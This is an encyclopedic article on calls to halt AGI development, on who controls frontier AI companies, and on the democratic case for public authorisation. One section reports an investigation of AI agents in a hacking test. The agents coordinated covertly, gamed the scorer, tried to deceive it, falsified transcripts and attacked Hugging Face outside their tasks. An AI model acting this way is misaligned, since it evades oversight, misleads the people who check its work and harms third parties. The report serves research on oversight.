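# Calls to Halt or Pause AGI Development and the Case for Democratic Control

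## What AGI is and who decides about it today

Calls to halt or pause AGI development are demands that companies or governments slow, suspend or prohibit work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all kinds of mental work. Researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI company employees have made such demands since 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. A halt may be a pause, which ends after a fixed time or once developers meet stated conditions, or a legal ban with no planned end. Many supporters of a halt also object that a few technology executives now make this choice, and argue that the public should make it instead.

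Much of the worry concerns what might come after AGI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all kinds of mental work. One way to reach it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. This could happen fast, since each generation would be better at building its successor. None of these terms has a precise boundary. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work, so two people can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

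### How a company makes a frontier model

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their scarcest input is compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, which depends on specialised chips.

Training starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers. The network first predicts the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing and code, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each error. This stage can occupy many thousands of chips for months. The company then gives the network tasks such as programming problems and reinforces behaviour that scores well. Staff test the resulting model for useful and dangerous abilities. The company may then sell access to everyone, offer it to selected customers first, or keep the model for its own use.

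Over a year or more, executives decide whether to order the compute, start the training run, continue it, use the model internally, and release it. The order for compute comes first and is hard to reverse. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it and has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Bills of that size give a company a strong reason to keep training models it can sell.

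### Who can start or stop a training run

Executives make most of these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a question.

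A board of directors can dismiss a company's executives, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later Altman was back, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode suggests that staff and investors can defeat a board even when it has the legal authority to act. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the firing, rather than concern about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

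Investors also have financial leverage. Several of Anthropic's suppliers own its shares, and their contracts govern when the company can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Regulators have a smaller part. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, on terms set out in a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and senior people at the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The terms do not let the attorney general stop a training run. Officials can also investigate after something has gone wrong. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under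 the memorandum, lists a Californian investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It also lists demands for documents that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

### Anthropic's filing, worked through

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The filing is unusually explicit about who controls a frontier AI company.

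Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Directors may give up profit for safety but do not have to, because the form requires them to balance these interests without prescribing the outcome (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

Control runs through two special shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described in detail. The first, the single Class T share, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and its right to do so has no expiry date. Four trustees were in place at the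 time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

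The other special share, Class F, belongs to a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not pick. It has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. A majority of the seven decides how to cast the vote, so any four founders can direct it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

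If the trustees came to believe that a planned training run was too dangerous, they could not order Anthropic to cancel it. In its filing, Anthropic denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They could instead replace directors until a majority of the board shared their view, and that majority could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The founders' three seats would not be enough to block this. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees, who hold a separate class of stock with votes on a few matters, side with them. The trustees have real power, but it is slow and open to challenge, and it depends on people outside the company learning about the run in time.

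Public shareholders have very little voting power. They can buy Class A stock, which carries one vote per share and the remaining 49.9% of the total vote. The founders hold some of this stock too, about 240 million shares each. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. There are two exceptions. If the founders cannot form a majority on a question, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so Class A holders in effect decide it. The Class F share also lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, which could be decades away. Even then, the trust would continue to elect most of the board.

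According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but both hold a class of shares with no vote on general matters.

This arrangement appeals to people who want AI development to slow down, because shareholders impatient for returns cannot force the founders to hurry. Vonk reported that the founders told investors in writing that Anthropic keeps the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if it loses ground to competitors. But the arrangement also means that nobody outside a group of about a dozen people can make them take that option. Voters and their representatives have no say except through any laws they pass.

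### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights, not the size of its stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts that stake at 26% as of the October 2025 restructuring, with Microsoft at roughly 27% and employees and other investors holding the rest. Those proportions may change again, since the company filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

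On paper, OpenAI is subject to a stronger check than Anthropic. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security matters, the commercial company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases. During development, it has a more general right to review safety practices and approve the company's actions on them, but it is uncertain how far that right would extend to a training run already under way.

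The weak point is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company governs itself because the law requires it to publish so little.

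Google DeepMind is part of Google, with no trust or foundation above it. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management, which answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Anyone can buy Alphabet shares, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through stock that carries ten votes a share.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

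AI has begun to do a growing share of AI research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research, and that each is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz found the same idea at the centre of Anthropic's business plan, along with a warning to investors that the company would lose to its rivals without it. These are the judgements of insiders with a commercial stake, which is a reason for some caution, although many of these insiders were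 also asking for the means to slow their own industry. If they are right, boards and legislatures will have less time to make decisions between one generation of models and the next.

The other event was an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

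OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in, and agents given these tended to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal repository. Some noticed traces of the others there and set up a message board by creating directories in the repository's cache. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

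Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained this way, so they started trying to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face on July 11, which about 700 agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

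METR acknowledges the limits of these findings. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit also excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Still, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

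The attack happened during an internal test and involved at least one internal model, so a committee with the power to halt releases would have had no release to halt. OpenAI also controlled what outsiders could find out. It invited the investigators, set the dates they could examine, and had the right to redact any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its conclusions. It also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from letting investigators in.

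## The case against leaving the decision to technology executives

Company law lets executives and directors order a training run, but critics deny that it entitles them to take a risk on everyone else's behalf. Some executives partly agree. In November 2025 the CBS interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). The signatories of the 2023 open letter had already objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders".

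Nobody elects the head of a drug company either, so the complaint needs an argument behind it. In steps, it runs:

1. The choice whether to build AGI affects everyone.
2. Building it exposes everyone to a risk of serious and perhaps irreversible harm.
3. Most of those people have not consented to the risk.
4. The people who make the choice stand to profit from going ahead.
5. Therefore the choice needs public authorisation.

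The first four steps are factual claims and the fifth is a moral one, so the argument needs a moral principle to connect them. Its defenders might say that people should have influence over whatever affects them, or that nobody may expose others to serious danger without their consent, but these principles support different conclusions.

### Being affected by a decision

The all-affected principle in democratic theory is the idea that people should influence whatever affects them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Even if American voters backed the scheme, people harmed abroad would have grounds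 for complaint but no democratic way to pursue it. People outside the United States are in much the same position with AGI developers in California.

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl also asked whether people who pay more tax should have more say. Fung and Gray add that influence can mean much less than a vote, such as a chance to speak, or only a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect others. Step 1 therefore secures less than it seems to, because a company could satisfy the weakest version of the principle by publishing a study of AGI's likely effects and answering the comments, and then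 build whatever it liked.

### Risk without consent

Steps 2 and 3 matter more to the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of someone who throws a brick from a high building without checking whether anyone is below. Most people would say this wrongs the passers-by even if the brick misses.

But a strict right against unwanted risk would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, so any resident could forbid everyone else to drive. The entry calls the result "a society of stalemates". The right must therefore have exceptions, and philosophers have struggled to say which. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that theories of rights have no natural cut-off below which a small probability of harm stops mattering. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that such a right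 seems untenable unless someone can adequately explain the threshold.

Uncertainty about how large a risk must be before it requires consent creates hard cases near the threshold, but AGI may be nowhere near it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%. The paper argues for a prohibition, but it takes the figure from several aggregations of expert opinion. No plausible rule would let a driver run a 10% risk of killing one pedestrian. However, someone who puts the danger from AGI at one in a billion can reasonably treat it like driving, as a risk people may impose without consent. Much of the disagreement about consent is therefore disagreement about the size of the risk.

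The encyclopedia entry suggests also considering what people get in return for bearing a risk. Drivers accept the danger from other drivers because they can all travel, and a risk may be acceptable if it is part of a fair system that benefits the person who bears it. AGI currently does badly on this test. A farmer in Bolivia cannot impose a comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders. The companies could answer that she will get better medicines and cheaper goods, but that will depend on later decisions in which she has no more say than she has now.

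The companies also have no agreed safety standard to cite. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how to define acceptable risk in a way meaningfully tied to harm. Until someone answers it, anyone who declares a frontier model safe enough is making a technical judgement and also a value judgement on other people's behalf.

### What the profit motive adds

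Step 4 is popular with critics, but it is the least necessary step in the argument. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI chief executives, contrasts their companies with states that planned earlier technological futures, such as South Korea with its nuclear programme. The study argues that a state answers to the public whose future it is planning, while AI companies owe duties to investors. The same chief executives who build the technology also tell the public what it means. South Korea is an awkward example, because it began building nuclear power stations under an authoritarian president, but the contrast holds for democracies.

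A conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to distrust someone's judgement about risk, but it does not explain what would be wrong with an unbiased person deciding for everyone. Suppose the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, approved or rejected every training run. The conflict-of-interest objection would no longer apply, yet billions of people would still face a risk that a handful of strangers had accepted for them. Anyone who still objects is objecting to the lack of consent, which a better-designed board would not fix.

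### Lazar and Pascal on inputs and control

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, a former domestic policy adviser in the Biden White House, made the democratic case most fully. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they asked whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They revised the essay a month later for Harvard's Ash Center as *AGI and Democracy*.

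They complained that public debate had dealt only with guardrails, meaning rules to reduce the harm from AI that companies would build anyway. They wanted a "greenlight" first, an explicit public decision on whether to build AGI. They denied that AGI was inevitable and pointed to human cloning as something societies had chosen to hold back. In their view, a board of directors, however well-meaning, cannot represent everyone whose life AGI would change.

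Lazar and Pascal also distinguished democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that accepts inputs asks the public for its views on questions the company has picked, whereas under democratic control the public also picks the questions and can refuse the whole project. They expected the difference to matter at many points on the way to AGI, such as the choice of training data, where the public interest would conflict with investors' returns. Once investors had put tens of billions of dollars into a company, they argued, that investment would determine its agenda whatever its corporate structure.

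In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI "constitution", a set of written rules for a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on the result and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own rules. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The participants' answers shaped a working model, but Anthropic had asked them how a model should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one.

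In 2016 Altman described something closer to control when he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI did not do this, as the philosopher Émile Torres points out in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in Truthdig.

Lazar and Pascal call the companies' unilateral pursuit of AGI "self-evidently undemocratic", but that claim needs an argument. Companies make many decisions with large public effects, and few people think democracy requires a vote on each. The second half of the essay gives a reason to treat AGI differently that does not rely on extinction. AGI that did exactly what people asked would probably be better than people at writing and enforcing rules, so clubs, workplaces and government agencies would hand it more and more of that work. Over time, people might let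 it choose which tasks to pursue, and eventually set society's priorities. Officials could still overrule it, but decades of experience with automation suggest that they would fail to do so. This forecast about human habits has no probability attached, but it gives readers who doubt stories of rogue AI another reason to accept step 2.

If the public decides it wants AGI, Lazar and Pascal recommend close democratic oversight and a "public option", a capable developer working purely in the public interest alongside the private ones. A public developer would address their worry about investors, but it would not reduce the danger that people will hand government over to AGI, and might even hasten it.

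### A veto, a vote or regulation

The argument does not give each person a veto, for the same reason that no pedestrian may forbid all driving. It supports a vote more strongly, since everyone shares the risk and a vote treats them as equals. But none of the five steps favors a referendum over other democratic methods. Voters could elect a legislature that decides, or leave the question to a citizens' assembly of randomly selected people. Democracies already license nuclear reactors and new medicines through agencies that act under statutes, and few people demand a referendum on each reactor.

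Regulation would be enough, but only if it included the power to refuse permission. If an agency could only attach conditions to AGI, executives would still decide whether to build it. The argument therefore supports requiring prior approval from a body that answers to the public.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes what would make public approval more than a formality. Participants must credibly represent the public, the proceedings must be open to review, and the institution must consider participants' views and either adopt them or justify not doing so. The paper also proposes thresholds so that only weightier decisions need the full public procedure. Under this model, a legislature might decide whether companies may train AI beyond a certain level of capability and leave individual training runs to a regulator.

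Consent is harder to obtain outside the United States. A decision by Congress would give Americans a say, but it would leave out more than nine-tenths of the people at risk, and no institution can yet speak for them.

### Five objections

In a 2024 Vox essay, Sigal Samuel disputed the claim that high usage, such as ChatGPT's 100 million active users two months after launch, proves that the public has consented. Samuel argued that consent has to be informed and free, while many users know little about the downsides of AI and many feel they must use it to keep up at work. The point about work may be too broad, since people also learn to drive because their jobs require it. Samuel's better argument is that people who accept an existing tool, for example by asking a chatbot to tidy an email, have not agreed to a project to outdo human beings at everything.

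The risks of AGI would also fall on people who never use a chatbot. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) argues that an AI assistant that refuses on principle to buy meat does not coerce a customer who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Competition can therefore make it tolerable for a company to choose its AI's values without a vote. This argument does not extend to the decision to build AGI, because people cannot escape the risks by switching to another company.

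A second objection is that the public knows too little. Few voters could assess a training method, but Samuel argued that they should choose the direction, including whether certain kinds of AI should exist, and leave the details to specialists. The two are hard to separate completely, because the right direction depends partly on how dangerous AGI is, which specialists are better placed to estimate.

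Having expertise is different from having the authority to decide. A patient who could not follow an operation still decides whether to have it. This argument supports the public's right to choose even if the public might choose badly. Defenders of voting sometimes make a weaker argument, that large groups judge well. They rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns voters who judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, that a panel of experts could invoke it too, and that it assumes a correct answer exists.

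The objection that elected governments have already decided is stronger now than in 2024, when Lazar and Pascal could say that the public was choosing "by default". In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that invites developers to share models before release but forbids mandatory licensing, according to the newsletter *Welcome to June 3, 2026* (2026). On September 29, Trump and company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. An elected president has considered the question and chosen to rely on the companies' discretion. Critics who call this choice undemocratic only because they dislike it are confusing their own preference with the public's.

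Critics have better replies. A document signed at a White House lunch falls far short of the reviewable public proceedings that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* asks for, and Congress has passed no law approving the risk. Görgen also stresses that governments of the Global South could only watch. Still, the objection changes what critics can fairly demand. If American voters know the danger and keep electing governments that leave AGI to companies, critics in the United States will have to persuade those voters.

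Defenders of the companies also point out that nobody voted on the printing press, the telegraph or electricity. Samuel answered that none of these threatened to wipe out humanity, and that governments did negotiate limits on technologies that might, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But governments built the first nuclear bombs in secret and agreed the treaty more than twenty years later. Another of her examples, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, came out of a moratorium that scientists had organised themselves. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they hardly show that the public has usually authorised dangerous inventions in advance. Still, the fact that past inventors did not ask for the public's permission does not show that they had no duty to ask.

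The last objection is that governments might abuse the power more than companies do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. But a state that owned the most capable models could turn them on its own citizens. *Missing from the Future*, an essay on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes Amodei trying to keep AI out of large-scale domestic surveillance, while officials insisted that private corporations should not dictate US policy. The essay calls the government "clearly the bad guys" but finds the officials' principle reasonable. Altman also worries about people so frightened of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", SiliconANGLE reported.

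Much of this danger comes from owning the models, and public authorisation does not require ownership. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without being able to fly it. An official who can withhold a permit can still demand favours for granting it, including access for the security services, but courts and published reasons would make that harder. The objection applies more strongly to nationalisation, and to some extent to Lazar and Pascal's public option. Company discretion is a weak protection in any case. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that a company's own published principles cannot restrain state power.

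### Whether to build AGI, and who should decide

In the Truthdig essay, Torres argues both that superintelligence would be catastrophic and that executives are tyrants for building it without consent. These objections are separate, but they are easy to confuse because Torres expects that the public, given a vote, would probably end the whole enterprise, so both lead to a halt. A Noema essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* observes that people who accept AGI as inevitable give up both objections.

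The objection to letting executives decide whether to build AGI is separate from the objection to building it at all. If voters everywhere approved AGI after a fair and well-informed debate, the complaint about executives would no longer apply, but anyone who thought AGI would kill everyone would be as alarmed as before. If the heads of every frontier company privately agreed to stop for good, opponents of AGI would have what they wanted, but a believer in public control could still object that a few people had denied everyone else whatever benefits AGI might have brought.

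Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, opposes building AI no matter who makes the decision. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he expects everyone on Earth to die if "somebody" builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, and that could include an elected government with a large majority.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions the goal of building AGI on different grounds. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already threatens its own survival. Klotz infers that even well-aligned AGI might inherit the same liability. The comparison is shaky because it sets a whole lineage against a single species and picks lineages that happened to survive. Klotz asks for caution but does not want AI research abandoned. If the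 argument holds, it applies regardless of who controls AGI development.

Other critics object to the executives but not to the technology, or do not believe in AGI. The antimonopoly writer Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger than doomsday in the people building AI deciding how to govern it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats AGI largely as a marketing term. Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, complains that frontier companies act almost like states without democratic oversight, yet looks to OpenAI's bottom-up way of working for ideas about reforming democracy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues for building AI differently, with identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities and technical proof that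 operators cannot read what users do. Amodei also belongs in this group, at least by his own account, because he is uncomfortable with his power to decide, though he continues to build AI.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". Meeting only one condition would not lift the ban, so even if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely, developers would still need public support.

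## What the calls for a halt ask for

The 2025 statement is one of seven prominent demands since 2023 to slow, pause or ban AI development. The others range from a six-month pause to the closure of the world's largest computing clusters, and one is only for tools for slowing AI down later. The demands can be compared by what would stop, who would have to stop, for how long, and what would allow work to resume.

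### Who asked, and how many signed

The series began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. Some early names were false, which the institute blamed on malicious entries made before it tightened its checks, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

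No frontier company paused. Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Altman and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). It called for no particular action, so executives could sign it and continue training. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz thought the earlier letter had weakened this statement. He wrote that opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023.

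Within days of the pause letter, Yudkowsky responded with an essay in TIME, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium. That May, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a protest movement, in Utrecht. PauseAI (2024) set out its demand as a treaty proposal. The movement is small. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put its spending at under $600,000 in three years, and its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

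The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025, reached a much wider group. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. It had 32,214 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote about it later that month, and more than 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that autumn. The institute's count was 134,015 at some point after March 2026. These totals are a better measure of the statement's reach than of public opinion, because nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign.

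A month before that launch, more than 200 people called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, they included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Red lines would rule out particular dangers without necessarily halting the development of more capable AI.

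The newest demands date from the summer and autumn of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures from AI company staff when Stan (2026) reported on it on July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It later had 1,171. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argued that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited. A day later, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, published four demands to governments in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

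| Call | What would stop | Who would have to stop | For how long | What would allow work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with a government moratorium if they did not act quickly | At least six months | No test given; labs would use the time to write shared safety rules |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs and the large chip clusters used for them | Everyone, including governments and militaries | Indefinitely | No test given |
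| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers in all UN member states, under a treaty | Until it is safe, which may be never | Safety that developers can guarantee, approval from an international agency, and democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named, so presumably everyone | Until scientists and the public agree | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
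| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| ControlAI, September 2026 | Developing superintelligence | All developers, under government prohibitions | No end date in the headline demand | None in the headline demand |
| Future of Life Institute, September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, and any unlicensed system | AI companies in every country | No end date | For licensed systems, a guarantee of safety and control; for recursive self-improvement, no test given |

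### Where the line would fall

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but the institute did not name one.

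PauseAI's proposal covers any general-purpose model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Smaller training runs would still need the international agency's approval if they exceeded a much lower limit, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters as an example. That limit would cover a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the agency would have many training runs to review.

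A fixed limit on computation also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less. If better algorithms halved the requirement every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well inside the limit. Yudkowsky would lower the limit over time to compensate, in this example to an eighth of its current level after three years. PauseAI relies on its ability criterion and would also consider slowing improvements in chips and restricting the publication of more efficient algorithms. Demands that start with a handful of companies could therefore come to restrict what university researchers publish.

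GPT-4 is also an old benchmark now. In 2023, a ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped companies from building their next models. They have since built many such models, so the same ban today would forbid training a successor to any leading model.

A ban on superintelligence avoids this problem, since nobody has built it, but developers may not know before a training run whether the resulting system will be superintelligent. Mowshowitz reads the 2025 statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that people who think superintelligence is far off should expect such a rule to change little for years. That is a fair reply to them, but someone would still have to estimate the chance beforehand, and the companies would estimate it low.

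The Future of Life Institute has defined superintelligence inconsistently. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "most" of them. An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and medicine but managed people badly might be prohibited under the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

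Aguirre calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, which is a method of building AI, so a regulator would not have to predict what the next model could do. The regulator would, however, have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that does the research. Frontier companies already use models for a growing share of their research, and Aguirre does not say how much would be too much. Four days after his statement, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), called in *We must pressure AI companies* for companies to "immediately limit the use" of recursive self-improvement. Companies could accept a limit more easily than a halt, and they could claim to have met it by keeping a human in charge of each project.

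Most of the campaigns would not restrict existing or specialised AI. The 2023 signatories did not ask for a pause on all AI development, and PauseAI exempts systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Yudkowsky is the exception, because he would shut down the large computing clusters. He considered exempting AI trained only for problems in biology, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

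### Who would have to comply

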